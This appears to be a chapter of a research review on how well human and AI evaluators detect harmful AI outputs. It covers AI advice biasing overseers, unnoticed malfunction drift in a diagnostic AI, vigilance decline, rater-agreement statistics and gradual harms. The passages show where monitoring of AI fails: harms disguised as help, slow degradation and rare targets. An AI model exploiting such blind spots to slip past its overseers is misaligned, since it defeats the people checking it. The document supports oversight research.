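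Unfairness is also hard to see in a single case. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, explain that observers often lack a case to compare with. Someone who sees a civil servant treat an immigrant rudely may not know how that official treats everyone else. Group membership also usually comes with other differences. For example, a landlord may reject a Muslim applicant in favor of a non-Muslim who also has sounder finances. For these reasons, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assign people who examine many decisions over days or weeks to monitor group fairness, rather than whoever oversees each decision.

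Jakob and colleagues tested how well people detect unfair pay decisions when they have a standard to judge by. Participants first learned, through prediction and feedback, that an employee deserved a raise if the average of three performance scores exceeded 3.5. They then reviewed 256 close calls, supposedly decided by a panel of human supervisors, and flagged those they suspected of bias. Each case showed a name, a portrait, the scores and the panel's decision. In the first study, with 247 people, average d' was 1.66 and c was 0.15, which corresponds to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and flagging about 16% of the just ones. A second study with 487 people found a d' of 1.78. These results are respectable for hard cases, but the taught rule made unfairness a kind of error that participants could find by checking the performance scores, without comparing women with men.

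The first study also found that participants suspected bias more readily when the panel denied a raise than when it granted one, whether or not the employee deserved it. An undeserved benefit drew less suspicion than an undeserved loss. Across three studies, visible harm strongly affected how readily participants suspected bias (the criterion) but only slightly affected how well they detected it (sensitivity). If evaluators of AI behave the same way, they will be less likely to suspect harms that arrive in the form of help, such as a finished essay.

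### Overseers with an AI's advice in front of them

The reviewers of pay decisions had no AI advice, but many overseers see a recommendation before they decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested how this affects the criterion, analysing data from 290 people who looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, either as a plain yes or no, with an added explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation. The researchers calibrated the AI's advice to be right 70% of the time.

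The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d', but the criterion, c, did shift. Compared with people who had no help, c was lower by 0.19 with the plain recommendation, by 0.21 with the exploration tool added and by 0.34 with an explanation. Exploring evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. People who saw a recommendation accepted that a theme was present on less evidence, and their errors shifted towards false alarms. This is the study's "hidden bias", which did not show up in overall accuracy. For the evaluator in the base-rate example, a drop of 0.34 would raise the hit rate from 80% to 88% and nearly double the false-alarm rate, from 5% to almost 10%. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge did not affect the criterion.

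Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from the result about harm. The criterion measures how much evidence people wanted before they saw a theme, not how much they wanted before objecting to the AI. Each person also completed only 20 trials, so finding no difference in d' is not strong evidence that sensitivity is the same. Still, a company that compared only the accuracy of these designs would have concluded that they were interchangeable.

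Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked what happens when a recommendation comes with a longer account of the reasoning behind it. Their judges were five language models, so the study bears on human evaluators only by analogy. Each model checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements in 19 tasks, with customer reviews on screen that always revealed any error. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied the reasoning trace, from none at all to a step-by-step account that claimed to have verified every requirement. In the version of the task where reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described, the results over all five models were:

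| | No trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations rejected (hits) | 99% | 100% |
| Correct recommendations rejected (false alarms) | 39% | 60% |
| d' | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.58 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |

The long traces made the models reject more work but did not lead them to miss errors. Since the models already caught almost every error, the extra rejections were of correct work. The effect came mainly from three of the models, while two from Anthropic changed little. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the work is flawed, a detailed trace is worthwhile only when missing an error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If one item in 1,000 were flawed, the ratio would have to be about 15,000. The evidence against each flawed recommendation was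 visible, so the study cannot show whether a persuasive trace would hide a harm that is harder to find. It also did not test people on the same items.

People sometimes correct an AI's errors less than a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with each of its five answers marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in one version, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too generous. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, others that an AI had. When the proposal was too harsh and came from a colleague, teachers' own grades were 1.4 points from the fair one on average. An AI label increased that gap by an estimated 22%. When the proposal was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.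 Teachers could work out the fair grade from the marked answers, but they still left much of the three-point error uncorrected.

The most direct test of a gradual failure comes from medicine, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). With advice from an AI, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

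Half of the participants gave their own verdict before seeing the advice, and their unaided accuracy showed no significant decline. They could do better than the AI but often deferred to it. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests some took the growing disagreement as a sign of their own mistakes.

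One wrong recommendation looks much like an ordinary error, so a participant could recognise the decline only by keeping some kind of tally. The sample was small, and more than a third of the participants were students. But the decline was far steeper than most real ones would be. Overseers would have much less to notice if an AI lost a few points of accuracy over a year.

### Long watches and rare targets

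Evaluators also tire. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) extends the idea from factory inspection to people who label data for machine learning, but it uses the idea to classify their errors and does not measure how fast raters decline. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat sustained attention as a condition of effective oversight. They argue that supervising a fleet of self-driving cars becomes ineffective if it is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

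In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search pictures for a target often miss it if it seldom appears, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, gathered 62 comparisons from 29 publications and describe the effect as robust. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%, even when the targets themselves stay the same. The main cause is a shift in the criterion, as people come to expect no target and want more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern to novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites field miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is only one of several possible causes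 outside the laboratory.

A recent replication points to a different mechanism, mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Participants again missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The researchers did not control whose mind wandered, so the evidence that mind wandering caused the misses is weaker than the evidence that people miss more targets when they are rare.

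The two explanations are easy to confuse. If a searcher with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2% stops paying attention during a fifth of the displays and answers "absent" by default, both rates fall by a fifth, to 72% and 1.6%. As a result, d' drops from 3.3 to 2.7 and c rises from 0.39 to 0.78. Part of what looks like a stricter standard may therefore be inattention, which telling people to be less strict would not fix.

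Reading AI outputs resembles these tasks in some respects. A safety rater or overseer may read hundreds of acceptable outputs before reaching a harmful one. Preference raters, however, must choose one of two replies every time, so they cannot default to reporting that they found nothing.

Feedback makes a larger difference. Caruso and colleagues report that feedback after each trial tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, because it repeatedly confirms that there was nothing to find. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, they can instead start to apply a category more widely as it becomes rare. In experiments by David Levari and colleagues, for example, participants began to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became less common. Raters of AI outputs also classify items one at a time and seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so rarity might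 make them miss more harms, or it might make them find harm in replies they would once have passed. None of these experiments had people read AI outputs for rare harms, and the visual search results alone cannot show which effect would be stronger.

In a visual search task, people who look straight at a target, such as a letter T, will usually recognise it, but a reader can study every word of a manipulative or subtly biased reply and still not be sure that it is harmful. That difference also limits a promising remedy. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers planted known ones among the displays and told people afterwards how they had done. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had been planted, and eye tracking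 suggested that the planted targets had taught people which features to look for. A developer could plant replies that leak a phone number and expect raters to get better at spotting leaks, but could not do the same for dependence that grows over a year, because no single reply can represent it.

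## Agreement among evaluators, and what it does not show

When researchers don't know which cases were harmful, and so can't calculate d', they often measure whether evaluators agree. Reliability is how consistently the same material is judged, either by different people or by one person at different times. Validity is how well a judgement tracks the harm it is meant to detect. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of validity.

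### Correcting for agreement by chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 replies and each flags 20 as harmful, including 10 that both flag. They disagree on the 20 replies that only one of them flagged and agree on the other 980, or 98%. But two people who each flagged 20 replies at random would agree on about 96%, because both would pass nearly everything.

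Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each rater flags a reply. In the example p_e is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so κ is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the raters had each flagged 500 replies and still disagreed on only 20, they would still agree on 98%, but kappa would be 0.96.

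Kappa therefore depends on how common the harm is, as well as on the raters. For example, two evaluators might each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, like the one in the base-rate example, and make unrelated mistakes. Their kappa is about 0.58 if half of the conversations are harmful and about 0.01 if 1 in 1,000 is, although their hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases.

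Some researchers prefer measures such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by rare labels. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave each of 100 items one of two labels, and in one language all three agreed on 84% of the items. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.25, while AC1 was 0.88. For the two raters who share 10 flags, AC1 would be 0.98. That figure reflects how similarly they treat replies in general, whereas kappa reflects how often they flag the same replies, and when one raises a flag, the other does so only half the time. Kappa is therefore more useful in a search for rare harms, where the flags matter most. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) recommends also reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements.

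Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for missing ratings and for numerical scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. For yes-or-no verdicts, a pair counts as 1 if the two ratings differ and 0 if they match. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.02 / 0.0392, which is 0.49 again. On a numerical scale, researchers often square the difference, so the gap between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as the gap between 1 and 2. The usual advice is not to draw conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67, and to regard 0.80 or more as good.

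For ratings on a scale, researchers also use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_items is the variation from real differences between the items, V_raters is the variation from some raters being consistently stricter than others, and V_error is the remaining variation. An ICC of 0.27 means 27% of the variation in the ratings is due to the items. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

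Another version of the ICC, the consistency ICC, leaves out V_raters and so measures only whether raters put items in the same order. If one rater scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency ICC is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking two versions of an assistant, but not for blocking every reply that scores below 3, because the two raters would block different replies. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports both ICCs for four language models that scored mental-health conversations, and safety was among the qualities the models scored less reliably.

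### Whether raters agree with themselves

Two people may disagree because they hold different standards or because they judge inconsistently. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should also have the same person label the same material again later. If a rater often reverses her own verdicts, her disagreement with a colleague is weak evidence that their standards differ.

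*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind of harm that is meant to go unnoticed. Its 25 annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Ten of the annotators were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

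The annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged an alpha of 0.44 (0.51 for the experts and 0.39 for the rest). Agreement between different annotators was lower, at 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. On average, annotators kept 65% of their labels for a technique. They were most consistent on techniques with a clear outward sign, such as flattery, where they kept about 75% of their labels. They kept only 41% for "liking", in which the speaker exploits being likeable. Because annotators agreed only moderately with their own earlier labels, they could not be expected to agree closely with each other.

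Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes as learning, and some of them may be. Annotators described consequences in more detail the second time, and a language model that saw 30 of the later examples predicted labels on the main set slightly better than one that saw 30 of the earlier ones (0.536 against 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the same annotators had labelled the main set, so the result shows only that the later labels were more typical of this group, not that they were more correct. The annotators also became more certain of their answers, while agreement between them hardly changed. When they listed what might happen if the teenager gave in, they included only one effect on society at large in the first round and seven in the second, compared with hundreds of effects on individuals.

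How consistently people repeat their own judgments varies greatly with the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that its author, marking up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, made the same decision 99% to 100% of the time when a phrase came up again weeks or months later. These were stock phrases judged by firm grammatical rules, so the figure is close to the best anyone could achieve. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts twice tagged errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips. For the Italian descriptions, their self-agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.66 for English-sounding wording to 0.19 for a missing name, even though a missing name looks like a plain matter of fact. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each, then repeated the task months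 later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. A rater may likewise notice the same troubling passage on both readings but call it manipulation on only one of them.

Raters can also be consistent over time and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, but alpha between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Although a one-point margin is generous on a five-point scale, the contrast suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between raters.

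### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The most detailed study of expert disagreement about harm from AI comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages such as a distressed person might send a chatbot. The messages covered conditions from depression to eating disorders, ranged from mild to moderate to severe, and varied in how openly they were phrased. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, discussing practice ratings. They then independently scored every reply on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

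| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
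| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

The single-rater ICCs are all poor by the usual standard, and those for the two harm factors are among the lowest. Psychiatrists sometimes disagree too, even about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

The negative alpha for boundaries means that the psychiatrists agreed less than they would by chance. This can happen even when raters don't have opposite views about which replies are better. Suppose one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2. Two ratings of the same reply would always differ by two points, but two ratings picked at random from the whole set would differ only half the time, since the other half would come from the same rater, so alpha would be −1. The real ratings were close to this. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360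 replies, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. The researchers measured it by how far the three ratings lay from their average, in points on the five-point scale. It was largest for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.60) or support suicidal thoughts (0.60), followed by self-harm (0.57), and smallest for replies that might punish behaviour related to ADHD (0.46). The 0.14-point gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Even so, experts disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects, where one might have expected the rules to be clearest.

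The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because a safe but cold reply may lead a person to close the chat and never try again. C stressed that users come from varied cultures and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, since the system can't identify who is reading. A thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different, coherent philosophies of care, and that more training would not have made them agree.

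For boundaries this is convincing, because C's scores match the rule that C described. The evidence is weaker for the other factors. People asked to explain their ratings afterwards can usually produce a reason, and since each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. C also gave the highest harm scores, averaging 4.7 for severity. The study's rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so by that definition C found the replies less harmful than the other two raters did, even though C also rated their quality lowest. Jafari and colleagues instead take the high scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

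All three psychiatrists had trouble judging a single reply without knowing who would read it or what would happen later. Psychiatrist A gave the example of a reply that reassures someone who is ill, which may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Psychiatrist B pointed out that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, so each rater has to imagine a reader, and they may imagine different ones. In such cases, the psychiatrists were partly disagreeing about who the patient was and what would happen to them.

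### What averaging can and cannot repair

The usual response to unreliable ratings is to collect more of them and take the average. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For likelihood of harm, r is 0.161. With three raters the formula gives 0.483 / 1.322, or about 0.37, which matches the figure in the table. Reaching 0.75 would take about 16 psychiatrists per reply for likelihood of harm, and 32 for boundaries.

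Suppose a company hired 16 raters. A reliability of 0.75 would mean that a second panel of 16, recruited in the same way, would rank the replies much as the first did. This consistency is useful if the raters are all trying to estimate the same thing and their errors are independent. When raters apply different standards, the average rating reflects only the average standard of the people on that panel.

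The boundaries scores show how such an average can misrepresent the evaluators' judgments. On 163 replies, psychiatrist A gave a 4 and psychiatrist C gave a 2. In the rubric, a 4 means the reply clearly states the system's role, and a 2 means it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. The average is 3, which means a partial disclaimer in a slightly too directive reply, and neither psychiatrist judged the replies that way. A panel of twelve people who scored like A and four who scored like C would average 3.5, and a panel with the numbers reversed would average 2.5. Both averages could be highly repeatable, and the difference between them would come from who was recruited.

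A compromise can still be a sensible basis for a decision. Jafari and colleagues object to treating it as a neutral calculation, because it determines which errors a system will make and which patients those errors will affect. Strict boundaries may protect people who would otherwise rely on the system too much, but drive away others who have no other source of help.

### Where evaluators agree more

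Evaluators of overt harm can agree far more closely. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, asked 26 expert testers to write 726 prompts meant to provoke replies that assist crime, spread disinformation or behave unethically. Four models produced 2,904 replies, and 17 other people rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Alpha for their ratings was about 0.80. The raters needed only native English and some practice with the task, not a psychiatrist's training.

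In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate requests that fall between clearly benign and clearly harmful. They had a language model write versions of the same request at eleven levels of harm, from benign (0) to unmistakably harmful (1), and chose 150 prompts, mostly from the middle. Then 100 people in the United States rated all 150 on a scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings rose with the intended level, and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided them, which could come from a researcher or from someone in danger, was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

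Agreement was much higher in the red-teaming study than among the psychiatrists, but the two studies differed in the harm, the rubric, the raters and the spread of the items. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and we can't tell which from the headline figures. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

Agreement depends somewhat on the kind of harm, as the gap between suicide and ADHD suggests. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found a similar difference when comparing language models with human raters. Every model used to judge safety agreed with people less than 60% of the time on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. Li and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to prompts involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, and lower ratings to those involving psychological, social and institutional harms.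 These ratings reflect how seriously people took each harm, not how well they agreed, but they are a poor sign for harms that build up slowly, many of which are psychological or social.

Agreement also depends on what evaluators are scoring. When the same three psychiatrists rated the same replies for active listening and for boundaries, the ICC was more than three times as high for active listening. Raters can see whether a reply reflects what the user wrote, but to score boundaries they first have to decide what an AI owes its users. A more detailed rubric doesn't always help. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the second scale added little information.

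Expertise had a smaller effect. In the study of influence on teenagers, first-round agreement was 0.38 among experts and 0.29 among the others. Both figures are low, and the psychiatrists, who were even more specialised, agreed no more closely.

How much the items vary can outweigh all of these. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a follow-up to the red-teaming study, reports agreement separately for each model that wrote the replies. The raters, prompts and scale were the same for all four of the original models, yet alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. By the later count, raters marked a plain refusal in 63% of their judgements of GPT-4o and only 13% of those of Claude. This doesn't support Van Doren and Ford's earlier explanation that Claude's alpha was low because it often refused to answer.

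A better explanation is that Claude's replies varied little in how harmful they were. Raters gave 89% of them the lowest score, and most disagreements were between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. Raters gave identical scores less often for another model, Pixtral 12B, than for Claude (46% against 64%). But Pixtral's alpha was 0.69, because its replies ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, and small disagreements lower alpha less when replies vary that much.

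The ICC formula shows the size of this effect. Suppose raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and no rater is stricter than another. If the replies' true harm has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ICC is 2.25 / 2.61, or 0.86. If the standard deviation of true harm is only 0.3 points, the ICC falls to 0.09 / 0.45, or 0.20, even though the raters are just as careful.

This complicates the psychiatrists' results, because their average harm scores all lay between 3.9 and 4.8, near the harmless end. The poor agreement about harm may therefore be partly due to a lack of very harmful replies. Any search for gradual harm has the same problem, because ratings of the individual steps will vary little, so reliability will tend to be low however good the raters are.

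### Perfect agreement about the wrong thing

Reliability sets an upper limit on validity. If a randomly chosen rater scores each item, the correlation between the scores and the true amount of harm can't exceed the square root of the reliability. For the psychiatrists' ratings of likelihood of harm, with an ICC of 0.161, that limit is about 0.40. Averaging the ratings of 16 psychiatrists would raise it to about 0.87. But the formula sets no minimum, so even a panel with a reliability of 1 may give scores that are uncorrelated with the true amount of harm.

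Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations contain an overt harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, and 50 others are part of a slow decline that is visible only across a user's history. Two raters read the conversations one at a time, and both flag exactly the 20 overt cases. They agree perfectly (kappa = 1), and each rater's verdicts seem to confirm the other's, but both have missed 50 of the 70 harmful conversations. A third rater who flagged a few of those 50 on a hunch would lower the agreement, and a manager who selected raters for agreement might drop the only one who had noticed any sign of the decline.

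If three raters read all 2,000 of the accurate, polite replies the student got from her assistant and flagged none, their percent agreement would be 100%. Kappa would be undefined, because its numerator and denominator would both be zero. When raters never use a label, their agreement can't show whether they would recognise a case that deserved it.

Agreement can also hide different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another and explained their answers. In about 13% of the dataset, annotators who chose the same label had understood the text differently. Two safety raters might both pass a companion chatbot's affectionate reply, one because she thinks affection from a machine is harmless and the other because she assumes the user has plenty of friends. They would disagree once they learned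 that the user had none.

### Disagreement as error and as information

On one view, disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake. Raters get tired, misread the instructions or click the wrong button, and the findings on self-agreement show that such lapses are common even among experts. The remedy is then to write clearer instructions, train the raters, average their scores and have a senior colleague settle the remaining disputes. This works well when the question has a factual answer. For example, a name is either missing from a description or it isn't, so an expert who tags the omission on one occasion but not the next must have been wrong on one of them.

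The other view is that disagreement reflects something about the item or the people. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. A text may be ambiguous, or more than one answer may be right. Li and colleagues' findings give this view some support. A language model given 100 of one person's ratings predicted that person's other ratings with an error of about 20 points out of 100. When it was given the group's average ratings instead, its error for the same people was about 25. Purely careless ratings would not be predictable in this way. However, raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% counting combinations of traits, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%.

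Each view causes practical problems if it is wrong. A developer who averages away a real difference in values ends up with a standard that nobody chose. One who preserves every difference may train a system on raters' mistakes, or treat a rater who misunderstood the task as representing a minority view. Having people rate some items twice helps to distinguish mistakes from differences in values, because a verdict that a rater reverses a month later is a poor guide to their values. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the ratings separate by approach, and sending the replies they disagree on most for closer human review. The last suggestion is useful on either view, because a disputed reply deserves a second look whether the raters were confused or disagreed on principle, but selecting replies by disagreement does not help to find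 harms that all the raters miss.

When evaluators disagree consistently and on principle, one of them can still be mistaken about a fact. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could settle the psychiatrists' dispute, and B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." But B's position rests partly on a prediction that people who receive a cold reply will leave and not seek help elsewhere. A's tolerance of such replies makes sense only if that seldom happens or does little damage. Researchers could test this by following people who had received each kind of reply and recording who sought treatment. The psychiatrists would probably still disagree about what an AI owes its users, but they would be judging the same consequences.

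## Harms that build up over weeks and months

Researchers would have to follow people over time to settle the psychiatrists' dispute, and the same is true of most gradual harms. Without such a study, an evaluator has to compare the present with their memory of the past, and perception experiments suggest that people can do this badly even over a few seconds.

### Blindness to gradual change

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000), Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed people pairs of photographs that differed in one way: an object appeared, vanished or changed colour. For some participants, the first photograph dissolved into the second over 12 seconds. They knew that something was changing, watched for it throughout and then clicked on its location. Others saw the second photograph replace the first instantly or after a quarter-second blank screen. A further group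 saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what the researchers might have altered.

| Condition | Correct place, objects | Correct place, colours |
|---|---|---|
| Instant change | 97% | 92% |
| Change across a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradual change over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Guessing from one picture | 16% | 20% |

Results from the instant condition show that the changes were large enough to see. If participants who missed a gradual colour change guessed as accurately as the guessing group, then participants actually saw only about 14% of those changes. The groups were small (9 to 13 people each), but the gap between instant and gradual changes is far too wide to be due to sampling chance.

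A sudden change usually draws the eye, but a slow one may not. Simons and colleagues also suspected that people don't try to memorise the first picture because they expect any visible change to catch their attention. That would explain why participants found more colour changes across a blank screen than when the colour changed gradually in full view. One pilot participant worked out a better method. She studied the first picture, shut her eyes until the gradual change was nearly over, and then looked for differences.

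In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) examined what people see during a slow change. Participants watched a cartoon couch for up to 40 seconds without knowing that its colour could change. Only 43 of 198 noticed the change. When participants picked the couch's current colour from a colour wheel, with the couch still on the screen, they tended to choose an earlier colour. Those who watched for the full 40 seconds chose, on average, the colour it had been about 27 seconds before.

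Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, the visual system's tendency to blend what a person saw recently into what they see now. Blending usually helps, because the light in a room changes more often than the colour of a couch. In a further experiment with 185 participants, the couch turned into a boat of the same colour just as the question appeared, and the bias shrank. About half of the participants said they had noticed a change, though some may have meant the change to a boat. Those who said they had noticed nothing were about as confident as the others, so an evaluator's confidence would be a poor guide to whether they had missed something.

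These experiments lasted seconds, and judging how one's habits have changed since last year depends more on memory than on eyesight. They are therefore only an analogy for gradual harm from AI and don't show how often people miss it. They do show that a person can look attentively at a large change and still not see it. Outside the laboratory, the equivalent of the pilot participant's method is to record the starting point and compare it directly with the present.

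### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so measured later losses against stocks that earlier fishing had already depleted. Something similar can happen within one person's memory. Someone may remember last year well and still miss a decline, because last year was already worse than the year before.

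*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to measure how quickly people stop remarking on unusual temperatures. After a few years of similar weather, people mentioned it less, and their sense of what was normal seemed to come from the weather of two to eight years earlier. Yet the temperatures they had stopped mentioning still made the tone of their posts more negative. A fall in complaints about an AI system could likewise mean that users have got used to a problem that still affects them.

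A moving baseline hides a steady decline. Suppose a man's satisfaction with his friendships falls by one point a month for two years, on a 100-point scale. If he compares each month with the average of the previous three, he sees a drop of two points each time. His satisfaction normally varies by five points from month to month, so a two-point drop never seems unusual. If he compared the final month with the month before the decline began, he would see a drop of 24 points.

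A company can make the same mistake if it tests each new version of an assistant only against the previous one. Suppose the share of homework requests that the assistant simply completes rises by two percentage points in each of ten successive releases. Each A/B test would show a two-point difference, but the company wouldn't have measured the total increase of 20 points.

The format of a record also affects how people judge it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed some participants continuous data, such as a town's winter temperatures, and others a yes-or-no record of the same trend, such as whether the lake froze each winter. In experiments with 799 people, the yes-or-no record raised the perceived impact of climate change by 0.40 standard deviations. Further experiments suggested that it led people to see a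 sudden shift, although the warming had been gradual.

A comparable record for the student who began with algebra in September might show, for each week, whether she wrote anything without the assistant. A run of "yes" followed by a run of "no" would be hard to overlook. But an illusion of sudden change could also make a harmless trend look alarming. Liu and colleagues showed that people respond more strongly to a real trend. In signal detection terms, that could reflect a lower criterion (more readiness to report a change) as easily as greater sensitivity (more ability to tell when there is one).

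### Accumulative risk and trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that AI safety work overlooks harms that build up over time. They define accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. They analyze trajectories, meaning the sequence of a person's or institution's uses of a system and what changes along the way.

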